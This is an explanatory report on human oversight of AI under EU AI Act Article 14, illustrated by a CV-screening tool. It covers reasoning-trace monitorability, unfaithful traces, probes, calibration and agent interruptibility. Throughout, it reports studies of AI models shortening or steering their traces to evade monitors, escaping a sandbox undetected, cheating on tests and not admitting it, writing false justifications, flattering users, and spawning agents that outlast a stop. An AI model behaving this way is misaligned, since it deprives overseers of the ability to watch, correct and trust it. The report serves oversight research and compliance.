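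OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke this pattern. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control over its traces also increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them.

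In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published a study of how training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Инк, they found that newer models can more often solve hard tasks without writing out the steps. They attributed this loss of transparency partly to greater ability, but also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. They examined how well a model does without written reasoning and how far it can control that reasoning, but treated both only as indirect signs of risk. A model that can change its written reasoning does not necessarily intend to deceive anyone, and in some trials, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors.

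### How much visibility has gone

OpenAI reports that monitors could learn substantially less from Astra's reasoning traces than from an older model's. Most of the drop comes from shorter traces that leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs, and Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty traces. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared long traces. A software company whose interface lets it choose how much reasoning the model does can therefore recover some visibility by paying for more reasoning.

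OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text. If a task requires written steps, the model does not seem able to conceal them. This supports the argument from layers, but it does little to help the recruiter, because comparing one CV with one job advertisement is easy for a current model, and models can do easy tasks with a short reasoning trace or none.

AISI published its own results on 2 December. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers tested this only with explicit instructions and have no figures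 on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

An overseer can also watch what the model does instead of reading its trace, but this works better for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

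If the company builds the recruitment tool as an agent, its actions matter. An invitation sent to the wrong person is visible in a log, but a score that is eight points too low because of an applicant's surname looks like any other score. OpenAI similarly says that it is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it is deliberately underperforming or honestly failing.

Asking a model afterwards how it reached its output is a weak check. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated. When the researchers asked about the cheating, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated. A recruiter who asks a screening tool why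 it gave an applicant a score of 31 likewise gets newly written text, which may have little to do with how the tool arrived at the score.

### Did Astra's design cause the drop?

In early September, two days before Astra's release, the technology outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique in the model that increases capability but makes reasoning harder to see. Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", though Gizmodo notes that he did not deny that OpenAI used recurrent depth. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but denies that it intended this.

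Pachocki's main technical reply was that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4, a model from 2023. This rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that loops hundreds of times before it writes a word. It does not rule out an effect from less looping, since using every layer twice would double the depth and stay within that limit. Worried researchers also mostly fear that later models will loop more.

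OpenAI also says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not account for the change in Astra's control over its trace. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, likewise attributed the loss of monitorability to more intelligent models and not to changes in architecture, in a thread where he also called himself deeply worried. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues around the start of October. The three believe this was connected with their push to preserve monitorability, while OpenAI cites mishandled information and denies punishing them for raising safety concerns.

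These claims can be reconciled, because a model's control over its trace is distinct from its ability to work without one. Architecture could affect that ability without causing a change in control. According to Инк, the November study does count architecture among the causes of lower transparency. But Astra probably differs from its predecessor in several ways, and only OpenAI can train two versions that differ in depth alone. Until someone publishes such a comparison, any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

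An empty trace is equally unhelpful to a recruiter whatever OpenAI intended, but the cause affects what a provider could do about it. If looping is a large part of the explanation, providers could do without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested that developers might forgo a small gain in capability that would make traces much harder to read. If the main cause is that models are getting better, every strong model will have the problem. Pachocki seems to expect something like this, since he told reporters that monitoring would keep getting harder. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model behaves well, but has not published the limit.

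### When the trace leaves out what mattered

Besides being long, a reasoning trace can omit the real reason for an answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hints.

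The equivalent in hiring would be a line in the CV such as "referred by your sales director". If that line raised the scores of 100 applicants, and traces mentioned it as often as they mentioned the hints in Anthropic's test, the recruiter would see it in the traces for perhaps 25 to 39 of them. For the others, the recruiter would see only other reasons, such as stock planning and language skills.

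Requiring the trace to mention the hint may be too strict a test, though. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. So Anthropic's percentages probably overstate how misleading the traces were. They may still be the better guide for a recruiter, who would need the trace to name the referral to be able to discount it.

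Newer models have the same problem. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. In this case, the answer shown to the user was a better guide to what influenced the model than the trace was, which is a reason not to assume that the trace is the more accurate account.

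Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined when a model settles on its answer. They ran nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each written step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this was above 30%. They then checked whether the written trace had reached the answer by that step. The trace matched the model's internal commitment on only 61.9% of steps.

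In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped changing but the model was still writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged. The recruitment tool could have fixed a candidate's score before writing a paragraph that seems to weigh a missing forklift licence against good references.

The results varied widely with the task. One model's trace agreed with its internal estimate on 91% of steps in a set of explicit logic problems, while another's agreed on only 4% in a set of planning problems. Training a model to reason at length did not reliably increase agreement. Li and colleagues compared three sizes of the same model family with and without such training. Agreement hardly changed in the smallest, rose from 50% to 56% in the middle one and fell from 66% to 56% in the largest.

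The method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it would not detect a model settling early on a wrong one, which is the case an overseer most needs to catch. The models tested were also much smaller than Astra. But one result complicates the argument from layers, because the problems on which written reasoning helped most were often those where the trace and the internal estimate agreed least. A model may need to write to get the answer right, yet produce text that does not show when or how it got there.

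Traces are therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a trace contains the sentence "the career break suggests low commitment", the software company has found something to fix, but if 300 traces contain no such sentence, it has learned fairly little about whether career breaks lower the scores.

### Looking inside the model

The model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, is another possible source. Researchers often study it with a probe, a small classifier they train to recognise a pattern in these numbers. For example, they might record the activity while the model reads thousands of CVs from men and women, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

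A probe that succeeds shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can change the activity and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this for the answers in their study. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and d is a direction of length one that stands for a particular answer, they replaced h with

h − α × (h · d) × d

Setting α = 1 removes exactly the part of h that points towards the answer. The reported figures come from whichever of four strengths, from 1 to 10, changed the answer's probability most, so they show how large the effect can get, not its typical size. The same method could in principle be used to remove the direction for "woman" and check whether the scores change.

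Companies already use models' internal activity to monitor them. OpenAI's monitoring system starts with probes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then read the reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This tested the whole system on a case OpenAI already knew about, so it gives little evidence of what the probes contributed.

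Tools for examining a model's internal workings are still a long way from giving a recruiter a readable account of a score. A probe finds only the pattern that someone trained it to find. According to *Understanding AI*, research into models' internal mechanisms has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising what models do. Using these tools also requires access to the numbers inside the model, which the model provider has but a customer who only sends and receives text does not. A software company that builds its product on a model with downloadable weights can run such tests itself.

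### What "correctly interpret the output" can mean

Article 14(4)(c) requires that overseers be able to correctly interpret the output. This cannot mean that they must be able to follow the calculation that produced it, because no tool built on a language model could comply at present. A fluent explanation cannot be enough either, because every such tool would then comply, including one whose explanations had nothing to do with its scores.

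The provision refers to interpreting the output, not the model. On a sensible reading, the recruiter must be able to tell what a score of 72 means, what the tool compared to produce it, and how far she can rely on it. She can know this without a faithful trace of how the model reached the score, just as she can use a language certificate without seeing how the examiner marked each answer, but she does need accurate information about what the tool shows her.

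This makes the labels on the screen part of compliance. Suppose the software company shows the trace under the heading "Why this applicant scored 72". Given the evidence on faithfulness, this heading is often false, and it leads the recruiter to misinterpret the text. "Notes the model wrote before giving the score" would be accurate, and adding that the notes may leave out factors that affected the result would be better still.

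The word "available" in the provision's reference to interpretation tools raises the same difficulty as "technically feasible" in paragraph 3. Here too, it makes more sense to ask what a careful company could have obtained when it picked the model. But the company would not necessarily have to pick the model with the longest traces, because there may be better ways to help the recruiter.

### Does the recruiter need the model's reasoning?

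At 240 words a minute, a 2,000-word trace takes more than eight minutes to read, and the traces for 300 applicants take about 42 hours. An 800-word CV takes a little over three minutes, so the recruiter could read all 300 CVs in about 17 hours.

Reading the trace may not make the recruiter better at spotting errors either. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Automated monitors can have a similar problem. In one AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule, and 51% when it could also read the full traces. This result runs against the usual finding that traces help monitors, and OpenAI has not explained it or published the number of records. Perhaps a plausible account of an action makes the action look harmless, an effect that could also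 mislead a busy recruiter.

Passages from the CV are much easier to check. For each requirement in the job advertisement, the tool can show the sentence it takes as evidence. Ordinary code can confirm that the sentence occurs in the application and block any quotation that does not. The recruiter then needs only a few seconds to decide whether "coordinated inbound deliveries for two sites" counts as planning experience, and she does not have to trust any account of how the model works.

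The passages that the tool misses matter at least as much as those it quotes. If it overlooks an applicant's most relevant job, the supporting quotations will look thin but not wrong. The screen should therefore also list the requirements for which the tool found nothing and link to the full application, because many unfair rejections will start with a missed passage.

Quotations do not show what determined the score. A tool could quote a forklift licence when the applicant's name or a career break made the difference. The software company can test for this without any trace, using the same method the researchers used with their hints. It takes a few hundred old applications, copies each one without the career break, and has the tool score both versions. Since a model may give slightly different scores each time, the company should have each version scored repeatedly and compare the averages.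 If the copies score six points higher on average, the career break affects the score, regardless of what the traces contain.

The company can also leave the model less to explain. It can ask the model only whether the CV meets each of five requirements, and have ordinary code calculate the score by adding up fixed weights, say 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. An applicant who meets the first, second and fourth requirements gets 70, and the recruiter can see why. The model may still judge a requirement wrongly, or judge it differently for men and women, so the company still has to run the tests. But the recruiter can check each judgment separately against the CV. If she finds evidence for the third requirement that the tool missed, she ticks the box and the score becomes 90.

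Under this design, the software company's staff can still search stored traces for reasons that should play no part in hiring, and look up the trace for a particular application if the applicant complains. Traces would matter more for the agent version of the tool, since an overseer may need to know what the agent is about to do.

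## Does the model show when it is likely to be wrong?

If the recruitment tool judges five requirements separately, 300 applications produce 1,500 judgments. Checking them all at 20 seconds each would take the recruiter more than eight hours, so she has to choose which ones to check. That would be much easier if the model expressed doubt about the judgments it was likely to get wrong. Whether it does depends heavily on its post-training, and some common training methods make its expressions of doubt less reliable.

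### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

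ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins.

Suppose the software company checks 100 judgments that the model gave with 90% confidence and finds that 70 were right. The gap is 20 points, and because all the judgments fall into one bin, the ECE is 0.20. The company then checks another 100 judgments, given with 60% confidence, and finds that 55 were right. That gap is 5 points, and the ECE for all 200 judgments is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

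A low ECE does not guarantee a useful signal. A model that gave 70% confidence to every one of the first 100 judgments would have an ECE of zero, but the recruiter still could not tell which 30 were wrong. The Brier score better reflects whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Giving 90% confidence to all 100 judgments scores 0.25, and giving 70% scores 0.21. A model would score 0.14 if it gave 96% confidence to 50 judgments, of which 48 were right, and 44% to the other 50, of which 22 were right. The recruiter could then concentrate on the second group, which contains 28 of the 30 errors.

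Confidence also has to refer to a claim that can be right or wrong. A score of 72 out of 100 is not such a claim, so no one can say whether the model was too confident about it. "This CV shows at least five years of stock planning" is one. So is "This applicant would do the job well", but the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Three ways a model can signal doubt

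The first signal is the probability the model calculates for each possible next token. If the software company asks whether a CV mentions a forklift licence and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as a measure of confidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes an early test of this measure on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. When its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability, only 55% were right. A software company that had set a confidence threshold for one model could not have kept it for the other.

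Token probabilities work best as a sign of likely error when answers are short and fixed. In a longer text, the model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same fact, such as "licence" and "certificate", so a low probability may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the fact. A reasoning trace can make the model look too certain, because once the trace has reached a conclusion, the final "yes" is nearly certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Many commercial interfaces also restrict access to these probabilities.

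The software company can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether their answers are correct. It identifies one direction in the activity that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04. So the model may contain the information the recruiter needs, but that information may have almost no influence on the number she sees.

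The third signal is the model declining to answer, for example by writing "the CV does not say". This is the easiest signal for an overseer to notice, but it is not always easy to interpret. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that included recalling particular words from well-known books. Most refusals on the recall questions were about copyright, not doubt. The paper also cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, which found that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining them.

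### How post-training weakens the signals

Pre-training tends to produce good calibration, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model gives too much probability overall to the statements it treats as plausible, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions of the training text. Training rewards better predictions, so it tends to remove the error. The paper reprints two charts, published by OpenAI with GPT-4 in 2023, which show that the pre-trained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

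A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from other facts. A hiring tool could run into the same problem with an obscure certificate or a small employer.

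Post-training can teach a model to sound too certain, and the problem can start with the people who rate its answers. Suppose one answer reads "She meets the planning requirement" and another reads "She probably meets it, but the CV doesn't say how much of the job was planning". A rater with only a minute may well prefer the first. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate such ratings, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters preferred firm wording, the reward model gives it high scores, and the language model learns to use it even where a hedge was right.

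Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. This is called direct preference optimisation. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested it with and without several corrections in two small open models. The uncorrected method had the worst calibration in both.

### Agreement and persuasion

Raters also like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy, and it matters whenever the recruiter can ask the tool questions. If she types "Isn't he overqualified?" and the model agrees, she has learned little, because the model may only be repeating her opinion. Newer models can also be sycophantic. In OpenAI's test on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers.

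The software company can measure the effect with a paired test like the one for career breaks. It gives the model 200 old applications twice, once with a note that the recruiter thinks the applicant is suitable and once with a note that she has doubts. If the model finds the planning requirement met in 75% of cases with the first note and 45% with the second, the 30-point difference is due to the recruiter's opinion and not the CV.

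Training on human approval might also make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models from that period. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the story and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In another task, computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

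After RLHF, human evaluators approved the models' answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and 14.3 points in the programming task, but the answers were barely more correct. Most worryingly, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, kept their arguments consistent and wrote programs that were harder to read. On the stories, evaluators also approved more wrong answers with complete certainty.

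These figures are probably too high for ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports that the code behind them cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the language model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When the researchers gave both models enough of the story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they did not directly test how often people would accept the corrected model's errors.

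Despite their apparent disagreement, both studies found that a model learned to persuade when its evaluator could not check the facts. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk of training on human approval, and say that training on users' feedback has already led real products to mislead people.

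Software companies also reward answers that recruiters like if they train the model further on clicks of a hiring tool's thumbs-up button. Most of those clicks will come from people who have not checked the CV.

### Why guessing pays

Developers who optimise a model for tests that give no credit for "I don't know" train it to guess rather than express uncertainty, even if they use no human feedback. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below a fairly good answer containing invented facts.

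The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the model's instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which seems to be a mistake.) A model that is 80% sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should write "I don't know".

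Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, not only to special tests for invented facts. This seems right, because one test that rewards honesty will have little effect if nine others reward guessing. The recruiter's problem therefore comes partly from leaderboards that neither she nor the software company controls.

### How well calibrated are current models?

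Models differ a lot in how well they show when they are likely to be wrong. For ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked models to answer each one and state their confidence. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

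Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, although several of those five answered a reasonable share of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, while the smaller and faster Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak baseline.

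Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, and more reasoning usually helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with the high setting (lower is better). A software company that switches to a smaller model to save money may therefore lose calibration as well as accuracy, and it might not notice the loss of calibration if it tests only accuracy.

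Models' stated confidence is less reliable on much harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, for which the data company Scale AI publishes a calibration error based on the models' stated confidence. This version of the measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. According to Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 46% of the questions and had a calibration error of 51%. A model with the same accuracy that gave 97% as its confidence in every answer would have about the same error. GPT-5.4 Pro was right on 44%, with a calibration error of 38%.

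Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was thus among the best-calibrated models on one test and badly overconfident on another. The tests use different measures, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. More likely, calibration depends on the questions, and a model's stated confidence does not fall far enough when they become much harder. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better. But a calibration figure from a model provider's benchmark is still weak evidence of how the model will judge Polish warehouse CVs.

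Developers can improve calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a training method that has the model state its confidence after reasoning, then rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. Afterwards, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence, and its accuracy did not fall. The paper suggests that a usable signal already exists after pre-training and that the method mainly teaches the model to express it. This fits the finding that the internal estimate and the stated confidence are nearly unrelated. If both findings hold for the largest models, poor calibration is to a considerable extent a result of how developers choose to train them.

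### Right once or right every time

The recruiter normally sees one answer per question. Even if it is right, she does not know whether the model would give it again, or would give the same answer if the applicant had worded the CV slightly differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 models, using 544 simple questions in groups of four closely related variants. Most people can answer these questions. One, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

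The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counted a group as solved only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants. The same five models then averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. A weaker model scored only 18.6%, although it could nearly always solve a group when it needed to succeed only once in several tries.

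The benchmark makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% were errors in visual perception, which matter less for a tool that reads CVs as text than for one that reads scans. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months.

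If the tool is right in 97% of its judgments and the errors are independent, the chance that all five judgments about an applicant are right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. In a pool of 300, about 42 applicants would have at least one wrong judgment. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on unusual CVs, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some would have several wrong judgments.

Inconsistency is also a fairness problem. Two applicants with practically the same experience may get different results because one wrote "coordinated" and the other "organised", and nobody looking at either application alone would see anything wrong.

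Setting the model to always pick the most likely token makes its answers more repeatable but no more likely to be right. It also conceals the inconsistency, because the recruiter would see the same answer each time, whether the model was nearly certain or almost evenly split.

### What recruiters do with expressed doubt

A warning helps only if it changes what the overseer does. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the benchmark figure and traffic lights seem to have helped physicians. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single answer. Perhaps people respond to an explicit mark on a particular answer but not to a list that always looks the same. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

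Warnings can also lead people to reject correct answers, because many of the answers they mark will be right. Suppose the tool marks 200 of its 1,500 judgments as doubtful, and 50 of these are wrong. If the warnings lead the recruiter to overturn 20% of the 150 correct ones, she adds 30 errors. She has to correct more than 30 of the 50 wrong ones, or over 60%, for the warnings to reduce total errors. A total score such as the one in the physicians' trial combines both effects, so it can't show how much the warnings reduced trust in correct answers.

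Because three out of four warnings are false alarms, the overseer may also start to ignore them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues think it is better in most uses for a model to be too cautious than too confident. That is reasonable for a model working alone, but a human overseer has to spend time on every needless warning.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to improve calibration, cautions that better calibration may increase people's trust in answers that are still wrong. That could make the recruiter even less likely to look for errors among the other 1,300 judgments, which carry no warning.

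The software company can measure all of this with planted errors, as before. It would show the warnings to only half of the recruiters and count marked and unmarked judgments separately. It could then use the results to decide whether to mark 200 judgments or only the 60 most doubtful.

### What the software company can repair

The company can correct stated confidence that is too high overall, commonly by temperature scaling. For a yes/no answer, the company converts the stated confidence p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and raises them to the power of 1 ÷ T. It chooses the temperature, T, that makes the corrected confidence best fit old cases with known answers. In the example of 90% confidence and 70 right answers out of 100, T is about 2.6. The same correction turns 99% into about 85% and 60% into about 54%.

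This corrects the confidence scores but doesn't change their order. If the model attaches 90% to right and wrong judgments alike, they will all move to 70%, and the recruiter will still not know which to check. The company also needs enough cases. If 70 of 100 checked judgments are right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%, and halving that range takes about 400 judgments. People who have not seen the model's answers should label the cases. The company has to repeat the exercise when the model provider replaces the model, or when the employer starts recruiting for very different jobs.

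The company can then set a threshold and send every judgment with a corrected confidence below, say, 80% to the recruiter. It can also add a "cannot tell" option to each question and state the penalty for wrong answers in the model's instructions, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. How sensibly the model uses that option depends on its training, but the company can test this with little effort.

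Asking a model the same question several times can show that it is unsure, even when it does not say so. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for a co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, so comparing them would have shown that it was guessing. Suppose the tool asks five times whether a CV meets a requirement and alerts the recruiter unless all five answers agree. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time for a particular CV, the recruiter would get an alert about 83% of the time. If it answers "yes" 99% of the time, the recruiter would get one about 5% of the time. This requires 7,500 questions instead of 1,500.

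Asking a question repeatedly does not catch an error that the model makes every time. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1.

A second model may catch such errors if its maker trained it differently, as in the physicians' trial, where the ratings came from three model families. The software company must give the second model the CV and the requirement, and preferably withhold the first model's explanation. A checker given only the argument is in the same position as the reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that using one language model to grade another can increase the reward for confident invention. Models trained on much the same text will also share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than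 agreement between two independent people.

The company can easily keep persuasive wording out of a tool like this one by showing only the yes/no judgment, the quotation from the CV and the corrected confidence, without the paragraph arguing for the judgment. A general chat assistant can't do this because its product is the text.

The company cannot access the well-calibrated estimate inside the model unless it has the weights, and it cannot undo the training that rewarded guessing. Further training on its own examples might help if the interface allows it. The company also gets no warning when the model makes an error consistently and confidently and the second model makes the same error. Suppose both models treat "shift lead, yard" as a job without planning duties, although at one large local employer it consists mostly of planning. The model will confidently deduct the same points from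 every applicant who held that job there, and no alert will appear. A line in the instructions will fix the error, but only after someone reads those applications and notices it.

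## Can a person interrupt, correct or undo what the model does?

A recruiter who notices a mistake must be able to override or reverse the output (Article 14(4)(d)) or interrupt the system (Article 14(4)(e)). Neither is hard to provide while the tool only gives advice, because a candidate's score has no effect until someone acts on it.

An agent changes things outside the tool. If the agent misreads the job requirements, it may have sent 140 rejection letters by the time the recruiter notices, and some of those applicants may take another job before a correction reaches them. Stopping the agent protects the remaining applicants, but it could leave an interview in the calendar that nobody has told the applicant about.

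### One run of an agent

Suppose the recruiter types, "Invite the ten best applicants for the planner job to interviews next week, and let the others know." The software company's program sends this to the model with its standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use, such as tools for opening a job application, booking a calendar slot and sending an email.

The model writes a plan to score all 300 applications, invite the top ten and reject the rest today. If the program shows the recruiter this plan, she can object before anything happens, perhaps because she wants a few days to look at the borderline cases.

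The model cannot send an email by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool, the recipient and the text, and the program carries it out. Before sending the email, the program can wait for the recruiter's approval, or use ordinary code to check that the agent has not already sent ten invitations.

The mail server confirms that the email has been sent. The program adds this confirmation to the text of the run so far and calls the model again. The recruiter can add a correction at this point, for example that the job is now part-time.

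The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final report. The program can end the run at any time, whatever the model outputs, by not calling it again.

### What the model provider has already decided

The software company writes the program, but the model provider's choices affect how useful each of these openings is.

The approval step works best if the model expresses each important action as a narrow, structured request. The recruiter can see what is about to happen from a request to email a named applicant. When an agent operates a web browser instead, she can learn little from a click on a particular spot of a page until the program works out which button is there. If a model writes and runs its own code, a single request could send all 290 rejections. The provider's post-training determines how reliably the model uses structured requests,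 and the software company decides whether to let it act in any other way.

Providers can also train a model to stop and ask the user for input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, reports that the company trains its Claude models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In its programming agent, Claude Code, the model asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it paused to ask more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action, while 35%, the largest share, were to offer a choice between approaches. The study does not establish that the model paused at the right moments, and a model may not pause when it is confident but wrong.

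The longer a model works without input, the more it can do before anyone checks. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. A recruitment agent could email all 300 applicants in far less than 45 minutes.

A model may also be able to start other agents. If the recruitment agent hands the rejection emails to a second agent, stopping the first does not stop the emails. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this as one of the problems that arise because existing legal ways of stopping a system do not fit AI whose activity is spread over many places. The software company can avoid this problem by sending every email through one program that checks whether the recruiter has pressed stop.

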